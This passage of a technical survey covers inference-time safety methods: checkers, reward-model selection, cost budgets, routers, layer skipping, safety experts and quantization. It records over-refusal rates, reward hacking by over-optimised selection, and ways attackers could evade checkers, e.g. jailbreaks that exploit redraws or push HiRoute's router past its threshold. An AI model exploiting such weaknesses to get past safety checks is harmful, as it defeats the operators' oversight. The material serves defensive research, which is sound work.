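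### Redrawing until a checker accepts

To save compute, the software can draw one answer at a time and stop at the first one a checker accepts. In products, the checker is often a trained classifier.

Let u now be the share of the model's answers that are unsafe, m the checker's false-negative rate and f its false-positive rate. Then

unsafe share of accepted answers = u × m ÷ [u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − f)]

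Suppose that 5% of answers are unsafe, and that the checker misses 10% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 draws, it accepts 50 unsafe answers and 9,025 safe ones. About 0.55% of accepted answers are unsafe, down from 5%, and the software needs an average of about 1.1 draws to get an accepted answer.

Allowing more draws cannot reduce the 0.55%, because if the draws are independent, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be unsafe as one accepted on the first. Only a better checker or a better model can lower the figure. A second checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would cut it to about 0.06%, but two classifiers trained on similar data will tend to miss the same unsafe answers.

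Redrawing can help an attacker. Suppose a jailbreak raises the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 90%, while the checker's error rates stay the same. The software now needs 5.4 draws on average, and 49% of the answers it accepts are unsafe. Each redraw is another chance for the checker to miss an unsafe answer. If the software instead refused the request after the first rejection, only 9% of attempts would produce an unsafe answer, but it would also refuse about 9% of ordinary requests. A sensible compromise is to allow one or two redraws and treat further rejections as a sign that the request itself is dangerous.

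### Why a large N can make answers worse

A related weakness of best-of-N is that the reward model only estimates quality, so the highest-scoring of many answers may be one it has badly overrated. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that makes the reward model score it above every good answer. Best-of-N picks such an answer 1.6% of the time with 16 draws, 9.5% with 100 draws and 63% with 1,000 draws. The reward model could still look excellent on a test of typical answers, because the flaw affects only 0.1% of them.

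In March 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem mathematically. They compare the true quality of best-of-N's answers with that of an ideal way of answering. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and constants and a logarithm are left out, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + ε × √N

The coverage C measures how rarely the frozen model gives the ideal answers. If the ideal method always picked from the best tenth of the model's answers, C would be 10. ε is the reward model's typical error on the frozen model's answers. As N grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates.

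With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.27 for 50 answers, 0.19 for about 160 and 0.91 for 8,192. These figures are upper limits on the loss, so an actual system may lose much less. But Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to √N. An operator usually knows neither C nor ε, and both can vary between requests, so the best N is hard to find.

Even with the best N, the shortfall can be larger than necessary. For a fixed C, it shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's shortfall would shrink in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large.

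### A more cautious way to select

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of always taking the top score, it works as follows:

1. The software draws N answers and scores them with the reward model, as before.
2. It calculates a cutoff k and gives each answer the weight max(0, (r − k)/β), choosing k so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
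4. It returns the first answer it accepts.

An answer below the cutoff is never selected. Above the cutoff, the weight rises linearly with the reward, whereas in the preference-training formula it rises exponentially. This matters when a reward is wrong. If the highest possible reward is ten times β, the linear rule makes an answer at most roughly ten times as likely as before, while the exponential rule can make it about 22,000 times as likely. The linear rule's limit depends on β and not on N, so drawing more answers does not keep increasing the influence of a wrong reward.

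With a well-chosen β, the method achieves the best possible dependence on ε. Its guarantee also holds for any sufficiently large N. Performance may fall slightly as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

The researchers tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions whose answers they could check. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each method could use up to 8,192 answers per question.

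| Reward model | Size (billions of weights) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. The cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, prevented that loss but gained almost nothing. Changing the reward model mattered much more than changing the selection rule. Across the three question sets, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The test setup also favoured it, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

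### The 2026 reply

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block had also worked on the earlier paper. Instead of average quality, they use the win rate, which is how often an answer beats a random answer from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win. They also judge the reward model by how often it ranks two answers in the wrong order. Developers usually train reward models on such pairs, and people comparing two answers rarely give either one a meaningful numerical score.

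By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that draws and scores answers, to within a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. The two papers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The reply also confirms that best-of-N still over-optimises when N is too large.

Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler remedy. The operator chooses a number M, draws N answers, and returns one at random from the top N/M. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, for example, the answer comes from the best 100. However large N is, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The operator still has to choose M, and they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a fixed, well-tuned N is acceptable. Sriraman and Block support the method with proofs but report no experiments.

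The win rate can be a misleading target for safety because it counts an answer that gives dangerous instructions as a single loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its rival. If one answer in 1,000 is catastrophic, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. An average score can reflect how severe that answer is, if the scoring scale gives it enough weight. Huang and colleagues' warning about large N is therefore more relevant to rare, serious harm, and the reply helps explain why best-of-N works well for everyday quality.

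Another approach treats disagreement between people as a warning. *DARC* (2026) observes that a single average score hides differences between users and makes over-optimisation more likely. Its method reranks a frozen model's answers using several preference judgements, or an estimate of how much people would disagree, and can penalise risky choices.

### InferenceGuard and "almost surely safe" answers

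A single reward can also hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A very helpful answer with a small amount of dangerous detail may outscore a safe but dull one. Some methods therefore use two trained models: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The operator sets a limit on the harm score.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduced a method of this kind called InferenceGuard. A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, followed in 2026. Each answer starts with a safety budget, which was 10 in the experiments. As the model writes, the cost model charges for harmful content, and the software updates the remaining budget z:

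new z = (old z − cost of the latest token) ÷ γ

The constant γ was 0.999, so later costs counted slightly less. If the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty in the theory and a very large one in practice.

"Almost surely" means "with probability one". If a way of choosing tokens had even a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the budget, its average penalty would be infinite, because any chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. Any method with a finite average penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability one. This is stronger than a limit on average harm, which allows some answers to be very harmful if enough others are harmless.

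The guarantee holds only if some way of answering stays within the budget and the software finds the optimal one. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the experiments are below zero. Most importantly, the guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so a dangerous answer counts as safe if the cost model gives it a low cost.

The working system can only approximate the optimal method. It searches in stages, so it can drop an unpromising answer before paying for the rest of it:

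1. The frozen model writes 128 possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The software scores them for helpfulness and remaining budget, and penalises those that have run out or seem likely to.
3. If none looks safe, it tries once more, discouraging the tokens that appeared in the failed attempts.
4. It keeps the best quarter and extends them by another 32 tokens, up to a total of 128.

One version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion weights that uses the main model's internal activity to predict whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished answer will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers to each prompt in their training set. The main model stays frozen, but an operator has to train the critic and needs access to the model's internals. *Safety Game* (2026) addresses the access problem with a constrained method for outside parties who can't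 see a model's internals.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which had no specific safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Both models have 7 billion weights. In the table, "fixed penalty" means that best-of-N subtracts five times the cost from the reward. "Budget check" means that best-of-N applies InferenceGuard's safety budget only after each answer is complete.

| Model and method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
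|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one answer | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, fixed penalty | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, budget check | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, one answer | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best of 200, fixed penalty | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Beaver, best of 200, budget check | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
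| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard was safer than best-of-N on both models and took less time, which supports the idea of checking answers while the model writes them. But on Alpaca, 9% of answers still exceeded the budget, so the practical system did not meet the theoretical guarantee. InferenceGuard also still took about 65 times as long as generating a single answer with Alpaca, and 33 times as long with Beaver.

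The safety-trained Beaver stayed within the safety budget far more often than Alpaca, at almost the same speed. InferenceGuard made Alpaca safer than Beaver alone but added a long delay to every answer. Using InferenceGuard with Beaver gave the best result.

The 100% figure needs caution because the same cost model guided the search and graded the answers. A different judge might have found some answers over budget. Searching many candidates for a low cost can also lead to over-optimisation. ARGS, one of the comparison methods, shows that a low-cost answer can be useless. When it chose Beaver's tokens using the cost model, 98.4% of answers stayed within budget, but the average reward was 0.01. Many answers were very short, and some of the published examples are barely grammatical. InferenceGuard's high rewards suggest that it mostly avoided this problem, although those scores also came from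 a reward model used in the search.

Ji and colleagues left testing against jailbreaks to future work. An attacker who can make the cost model underestimate an answer's cost could get that answer past the budget, and the theorem would still hold.

### LARA and the price of harm

A fixed penalty, such as the five in the previous experiment, is simple to use but hard to choose. If it is too small, harmful answers get through. If it is too large, the software gives up useful answers for little extra safety. In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues introduced Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which calculates the penalty from a safety limit. It scores each answer as

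combined score = r − λ × c

where r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the cost for harm, and λ is the price of one unit of harm. If λ is 0.6, an answer with one more unit of cost needs at least 0.6 more units of reward to win. Best-of-N then works as usual, with the combined score in place of the reward.

The operator sets a limit τ on the average cost, and LARA finds λ before deployment:

1. The frozen model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 sample prompts, and the two scoring models grade all 40,000.
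2. For a trial value of λ, the software weights each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), the same kind of reweighting as in preference training.
3. It calculates the average cost of the weighted answers. If this is above τ, it tries a larger λ, and if it is below, a smaller one.
4. It repeats the process until the average cost matches the limit.

Raising λ never raises the weighted average cost, so a binary search, which halves the range at each step, quickly finds the right λ. If the average is already below τ when λ is zero, no penalty is needed. Because real requests may differ from the sample prompts, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose a cautious λ, near the top of the resulting values. The resampling took about two minutes, not counting the time to generate and score the answers.

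The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two open models with about 3 billion weights each. Both first went through ordinary fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. Lower costs are safer, and the zero point has no special meaning. The cost limit was −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, which gave λ values of 0.6 and 2.0 respectively. Llama's limit was stricter because its average cost was already low. With a smaller λ, both models exceeded their limits, while a larger λ made them less helpful than necessary.

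For Llama, they also tried a range of limits with the best of 20 answers:

| Limit on average cost (τ) | Calculated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The measured cost met every limit that had a solution. However, the penalty λ rose more than tenfold between the limits of −4.25 and −4.50, and no penalty could achieve −5. Selection can only choose among the frozen model's answers, and too few of them had a cost that low. Meeting a stricter limit would require a different model or further training.

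LARA limits the average cost, which is weaker than InferenceGuard's limit on each answer. In Ji and colleagues' tests of best-of-N with a fixed penalty on Alpaca, going from 200 answers to 500 improved the average cost from −0.72 to −1.27, but the share of answers within the budget fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.2%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. Their cautious choice of λ leaves some margin for requests that differ from the sample prompts, but they do not prove that this margin is enough, and an attacker can send requests that differ greatly.

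### LARA compared with fine-tuning

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with two methods that change the main model's weights. Safe-RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model, then uses reinforcement learning to make the main model more helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit. SafeDPO aims for a similar result by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning.

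The main comparison used Llama's answers to 1,024 test prompts. Two public models with 7 billion weights graded the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separately rated both qualities from 1 to 10. The paper plots these scores without printing the values, so the table gives the reported rankings and the hardware used.

| | Safe-RLHF | SafeDPO | LARA with best-of-N |
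|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's weights | Changed | Changed | Frozen |
| GPUs for training | 4 for the main model, 2 for the scoring models | 2 for the main model | 2 for the scoring models |
| Answers written per request | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Result with the two 7-billion-weight graders | Best balance of all methods | Less helpful than LARA, with similar harmlessness | Best of the runtime methods |
| Result with GPT-4o-mini | Best balance of all methods | About equal to LARA | About equal to SafeDPO |

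All the GPUs were Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory. The paper gives no training times, so total compute can't be calculated from the number of GPUs, but LARA's training did not clearly need less compute than SafeDPO's. SafeDPO used two GPUs to train one model, and LARA also used two to train its two scoring models. LARA's advantage is greater for an operator who already has suitable scoring models, or who often changes the safety limit, since a new limit needs only a new λ.

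Fine-tuning used less compute per request than best-of-N, because its extra compute is needed only once, during training. Writing 20 answers instead of one adds 1,900% to the compute for each request, before any scoring. Reading an answer takes about as much arithmetic per token as writing it, so if both scoring models were as large as the main model, the total would be about 60 times the compute of one answer. The delay would grow much less, since the software can write and score the answers in parallel, but users would see nothing until it had finished choosing.

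The measured effect of λ depended on the grader. In the 7-billion-weight graders' ratings, best-of-N without a penalty gave highly harmful answers, and LARA's λ of 0.6 corrected this. Raising λ to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and barely safer by the same ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between these settings. Chittepu and colleagues argue that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness both tend to reflect general quality. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other graders.

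That explanation is reasonable, but the ratings also fit a less favourable one. LARA selects answers with a learned cost model, so another learned cost model may rate them as improved when a different kind of judge would not. Human ratings would help settle the question.

Both types of grader ranked Safe-RLHF first, so the evidence favours fine-tuning when an operator has the resources for it and expects the safety limit to stay the same. LARA roughly matched SafeDPO but used much more compute per request. The written rankings cover only Llama. For Qwen, the researchers plotted a smaller comparison on 256 prompts. They repeated the calibration on Llama-3.1-8B, and it again met the safety limit, but they did not compare that larger model with fine-tuned versions.

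## Choosing instructions, layers and experts inside one model

Best-of-N uses the same extra compute on every request, even though most are harmless. Routing instead decides how to handle each request as it arrives. An operator can do this with a single model by giving it different instructions for different requests. Software can also route inside the network, choosing which layers or which specialised blocks process each token. Developers introduced both kinds of internal routing mainly to save compute, but either kind can also make a model more or less safe.

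### Different instructions for different requests

Putting a long safety policy into a model's instructions often works poorly. In *PrimeGuard*, Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024) wrote a 15-rule policy that included bans on malware and tailored financial advice. When they added it to the instructions of Mixtral-8x22B, a large open model, the share of unsafe requests that received a safe response rose only from 60.8% to 77.2%.

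PrimeGuard uses the same frozen model as both guard and responder. The guard receives the whole policy, while the responder receives only the instructions to be helpful.

1. The guard labels the request as no violation, a potential violation or a direct violation. It also writes a short reason and a tip for answering.
2. If there is no violation, the responder answers with a tip that encourages it to be helpful.
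3. If there is a direct violation, the responder receives a tip to refuse politely.
4. If there is a potential violation, the guard reconsiders the request and writes the answer itself.

PrimeGuard requires no training because worked examples in the prompt show the guard how to label requests. Each pair of figures in the table gives the model's result without and then with PrimeGuard. An automated attacker produced the jailbreaks by repeatedly rewriting its prompts.

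| Model | Safe responses | Helpfulness (1–5) | Harmless requests refused | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 60.8% → 97.0% | 4.17 → 4.29 | 0.8% → 0% | 100% → 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.9% → 97.2% | 3.99 → 4.01 | 0% → 10.4% | 100% → 38% |
| Phi-3-mini | 76.2% → 97.9% | 3.88 → 3.74 | 12.0% → 20.0% | not reported |

The two smaller models refused harmless requests more often, which is consistent with the method's need for a model that follows complicated instructions well. The guard also produced output in an unusable format 1–5% of the time, so an operator needs a default for those cases.

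To compare PrimeGuard with safety training, Manczak and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, which had stricter safety training than the other models. Without PrimeGuard, it gave safe responses 97.6% of the time and refused 8.0% of harmless requests, while 48% of jailbreaks succeeded. PrimeGuard therefore brought Mistral-7B to roughly the same level without changing its weights. However, it delays responses because the guard has to write its analysis before any answer can start.

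In another test, using Mistral-7B, the researchers sent every request down the route for potential violations. Unsafe responses fell from 48 to 32 out of about 1,740, and mistaken refusals fell from 13 to 5, but helpfulness dropped from 4.01 to 3.50. On this model, routing helped mainly by keeping ordinary answers useful.

### HiRoute's threshold

*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard's written analysis with a small trained router, and the written rules with learned prompts. These prompts are lists of numbers that occupy token positions but don't correspond to words. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the main model unchanged.

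The router reads the model's internal activity and estimates the probability that a request is safe, p_safe(x). HiRoute then applies a threshold τ:

if p_safe(x) > τ, answer x as usual

otherwise, answer x with the safety prompts attached

The default τ is 0.95, so a request goes without the safety prompts only if the router's confidence that it is safe exceeds 95%. All other requests receive a shared safety prompt and a blend of four specialised ones, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. If the router scores a request 0.6 for economic crime, 0.2 for privacy and close to zero for the rest, the blend is about 75% economic crime and 25% privacy.

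An operator can change the threshold without retraining. On Mistral-7B, raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 increased the share of safe responses from 82% to 95% on validation data, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50.5% to 48.0%. The main results use a threshold of 0.95 and compare each model with and without HiRoute.

| Model | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
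|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% → 93.2% | 1.2% → 2.5% | 51.0% → 48.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.8% → 97.7% | 1.3% → 3.0% | 11.3% → 9.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | 40.2% → 94.8% | 3.0% → 7.0% | 22.0% → 20.0% |

A rival method, RPO, optimises a single defensive prompt. On Mistral-7B it produced safe responses 91.5% of the time, close to HiRoute's figure, but refused 40.5% of harmless requests. HiRoute refused far fewer, which suggests that it helps to let harmless requests bypass the safety prompts.

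The shared and specialised prompts also complement each other. In a preliminary test on Mistral-7B, the shared prompt alone gave 91.5% safe responses but scored only 5.3 out of 10 for helpfulness. The specialised prompts alone scored 7.4 for helpfulness but gave only 71.0% safe responses. In the main tests, the combination gave 93.2% safe responses and scored 7.4 for helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues report no running times, but the added compute should be small. The router has a single layer and reads activity that the model produces anyway during prefill, and the safety prompts take up only 20 token positions.

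The weak point is the router, which recognised between 80% and 89% of the risky requests in a held-out test set, depending on the model. If those figures count a request as risky whenever "risky" is the more likely label, the router should miss fewer at the stricter threshold of 0.95. When it misses one, the only protection left is the main model's existing refusal training.

HiRoute also raised the average share of safe responses under one type of optimised jailbreak from 34.6% to 88.3%. However, the researchers had optimised those attacks against the original models. An attacker who targeted the router could try to push p_safe above 0.95, which would remove every safety prompt.

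### How layer skipping works

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Some tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, are easy to predict and may not need all 32 updates. Token-level adaptive computation lets each token skip some layers. A small trained router computes from the token's numbers whether to run a given layer. If tokens skip eight of the 32 layers on average, the layers' compute falls by up to a quarter.

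Saving computation on one token can cause errors in later ones. A model stores two sets of numbers from each layer, called keys and values, for reuse with later tokens. Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compute Where it Counts*, explain that a shortcut can leave the next prediction almost unchanged but make these stored numbers inaccurate. The errors appear several tokens later, when the model needs those numbers.

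Their own system keeps all the layers and takes other shortcuts, such as lower numerical precision. A small controller chooses the shortcuts for each token, and by default the system recalculates the stored numbers at full quality every 16 tokens. The researchers trained the controller to keep text predictions accurate within a compute budget, and its reward contains no term for safety.

### What skipping does to refusals

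*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, October 2026) measured how layer skipping affects safety. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct ran every layer, it gave harmful answers to 8.33% of test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. With FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two existing methods for skipping computation, the rate rose to 41.67% and 31.25% respectively. Both methods also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 4.4% to 12.0%. The models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

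Li and Harris looked for the cause by making FlexiDepth run the layers it normally skips, first while processing the prompt and then while generating the answer.

| Layers that FlexiDepth ran | Harmful answers (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual selection | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| All layers for the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| All layers for the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
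| All layers for both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Running every layer throughout brought harmful answers back to about the original rate, so skipping layers caused the failure. Running every layer only on the prompt gave most of that improvement, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that whether a model will refuse is largely determined by the end of prefill. But this setup also made the model refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests.

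### Why more layers are not always safer

Li and Harris next restored one layer at a time while FlexiDepth read the prompt. With its usual selection of layers, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to half the prompts in this test. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so the result for layer 23 may reflect a difference of only one answer. Li and Harris also report that restoring some layers made answers less safe.

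A likely reason is that recognising a harmful request and refusing it depend on different layers. Given one harmful and one harmless request, a probe at layer 16 scored the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 showed a danger signal at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Later layers have to turn that signal into a refusal, and not all of them make a refusal more likely.

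In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report when it ran layer 21 on the prompt, but wrote one when it skipped that layer. Such reversals were uncommon in a paired test, where skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to safety, and an operator can't assume that a milder form of skipping will be proportionately safer.

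### How SafeDepth chooses layers

SafeDepth tries to learn which layers matter for safety. For each token and layer, a router estimates the probabilities of running and skipping. If h is the token's current list of numbers, the next list is

F(h) if p_run > p_skip, and A(h) otherwise

F is the original layer, and A is an adapter, a much smaller network that approximates what the layer would have done. Even when SafeDepth skips a layer, it still calculates the keys and values that later tokens need. The adapters and the router need training, but the main model stays frozen:

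1. The adapters learn to imitate the full layers.
2. The router and adapters learn together to save compute while keeping the model's predictions close to those of the full model.
3. When the resulting model gives an unsafe answer, the software reverses the router's choices at one layer and generates the answer again. If the new answer is safe, it tests individual tokens to find which choices mattered.
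4. The router learns to prefer the successful changes, some of which skip a layer that it previously ran. Harmless requests serve as controls, so that the router doesn't simply learn to cause refusals.

This search happens only in training. At runtime, the router makes each choice directly, without a safety judge or repeated answers. The safety stage cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and mistaken refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%. On a fixed set of 96 requests, it added about 5% to both compute and delay.

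| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Harmful answers, human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy, school mathematics | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
| Compute per response, school mathematics (trillion operations) | 3.697 | 3.193 | 2.598 |
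| Compute per response, WildJailbreak (trillion operations) | 3.969 | 7.072 | 5.340 |

SafeDepth is clearly better than FlexiDepth, but it repairs only part of the damage that skipping causes. Its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak is still more than three times the full model's. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 66.95% to 58.79%.

The compute saving depends on the request. SafeDepth used 29.7% less compute than the full model on mathematics problems, partly because its answers were shorter. On WildJailbreak it used 35% more, because its answers averaged 252 tokens, compared with 123 for the full model. A short refusal takes little compute, so a model that refuses less can lose everything it saves by skipping layers. Running all the layers is the better choice for an operator whose main concern is safety. SafeDepth is more useful to operators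 who have already decided to skip layers.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in some or all of its layers. A router gives every expert a score S for the current token, and only the K experts with the highest scores run:

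output = sum over the chosen experts of (S_i ÷ total score of the chosen experts) × E_i(h)

Suppose four experts score 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2. The first two run, and their outputs receive weights of 62.5% and 37.5%. The model stores all four experts but runs only two, so developers can build larger models without a matching rise in compute per token.

According to *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), safety-training the router and experts together can teach the router to send harmful requests away from the experts that mishandle them. This lowers the training error without fixing those experts. The paper proposes fine-tuning the affected experts separately from the router.

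### UpSafe°C and its safety temperature

In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) add safety experts to an ordinary model. They first train a probe on each layer and select the three layers where the probes best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 13, 17 and 18. In each selected layer, they keep the original feed-forward network as a general expert and make three copies of it to become safety experts. Two experts run for each token.

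Identical copies would add no safety, so two stages of training follow. The first trains the safety experts and routers on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, while the general expert is switched off. The second keeps the experts fixed and trains the routers on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones. UpSafe°C therefore combines training with runtime control. It adds about 1.6 billion new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

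The runtime part is a setting called the safety temperature, τ, which runs from 0 to 1. It adds a bias to the router's raw scores:

general expert: (0.5 − τ) × C

each of the three safety experts: (τ − 0.5) × C/3

C is a constant. If C were 6, a temperature of 1 would subtract 3 from the general expert's score and add 1 to each safety expert's, while a temperature of 0.5 would leave the scores unchanged. The software also divides the scores by a number that shrinks towards zero at both ends of the temperature scale, so either the general expert or the safety experts dominate there. Near 0.5, the experts' outputs mix more evenly.

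The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Higher figures are better throughout.

| Version | Average safety, four tests | Safety on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.8% | 65.2% | 93.6% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the same data | 84.3% | 77.6% | 90.8% | 53.1% |
| UpSafe°C, τ = 0.5 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 60.4% |

UpSafe°C beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure here, but the comparison favours it because it trained nearly 1.6 billion weights, while the fine-tuning adjusted only about 21 million. The safety score is also lenient, because it counts an answer as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five harm ratings. Results for harmless requests varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, UpSafe°C reduced the share answered from 96.4% to 82.0%, only slightly above the fine-tuned version's 80.0%.

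Sun and colleagues also placed Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion weights, in front of the original Llama-3.1-8B. This setup scored 79.6% for safety on WildJailbreak, compared with 90.8% for UpSafe°C. But the classifier is easier to add and doesn't require access to the main model's weights.

Raising the temperature generally made models both safer and more cautious. For a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased safety on WildJailbreak from 70.4% to 86.4% and reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 82.8% to 79.2%. General ability hardly changed. The same temperature can affect models differently because the same bias has different effects on different learned scores, so operators need to measure each model's behaviour before choosing a value.

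UpSafe°C adds 7.3% to the compute Llama-3.1-8B uses, far less than generating one extra answer would. It also increases storage by 19.8% because all the safety experts have to stay in memory. Any extra delay depends on the hardware and software.

### Testing the model as it runs

A change that an operator makes only to save compute can alter a model's safety, even if no weight changes. Layer skipping is one example. Another is quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of 11 models at their usual precision and compressed only the stored keys and values. They measured

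flip rate = refusals that became compliance ÷ all refusals before compression

Qwen-2.5-7B had a flip rate of 30.3% with a standard 8-bit setting in vLLM, a program for running language models, and 7.1% with a different 8-bit format. No precision was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, whereas Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits.

Operators often monitor a model's quality by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but this can miss a loss of refusals. When Xu and colleagues compressed Mistral-7B's stored numbers to 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model lost 15.2% of its refusals. Their explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's internal activity, while perplexity reflects all of it.

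Compressing the weights themselves can have similar effects. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that storing weights with fewer bits, or removing some of them, weakened refusals even without a jailbreak. A stronger safety setting does not always compensate. *AnchorKV* (2026) adds a safety penalty to a method that discards some of the stored keys and values. At a very high penalty, 78% of attacks succeeded, more than with no penalty.

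Compressing a model's key-value cache to save memory can also make the model look safer. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, did this to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average harm rating on one set of jailbreaks fell from 2.92 to 0.68, but its score on competition mathematics also fell, from 46.7% to 20.0%. The compressed model was no more willing to refuse harmful requests, and often tried to help but had lost the ability to do so. An operator who counted only harmful answers would have mistaken this loss of ability for an improvement in safety.

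Safety tests therefore need to use the same layer settings, numerical precision and serving software as the product, and operators should repeat them when any of these changes. The tests should include harmless requests and distinguish refusals from failed attempts to comply. Operators can fix some problems without retraining. For example, a procedure from Xu and colleagues finds the layers where compression damages refusals and stores those layers' keys and values at higher precision. It took about 35 minutes on one GPU, restored up to 97% of the lost refusals and added less than 1% to the delay.

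## Checking every exchange in stages: Constitutional Classifiers

Layer skipping and the safety temperature change how the main model computes an answer. An operator can instead let the model run as usual and have a separate classifier stop any answer that looks dangerous. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. The first version increased the model's compute by almost a quarter. A redesign reduced the increase to about 1%, and the company has published the added compute at each step of the redesign.

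### The 2025 system

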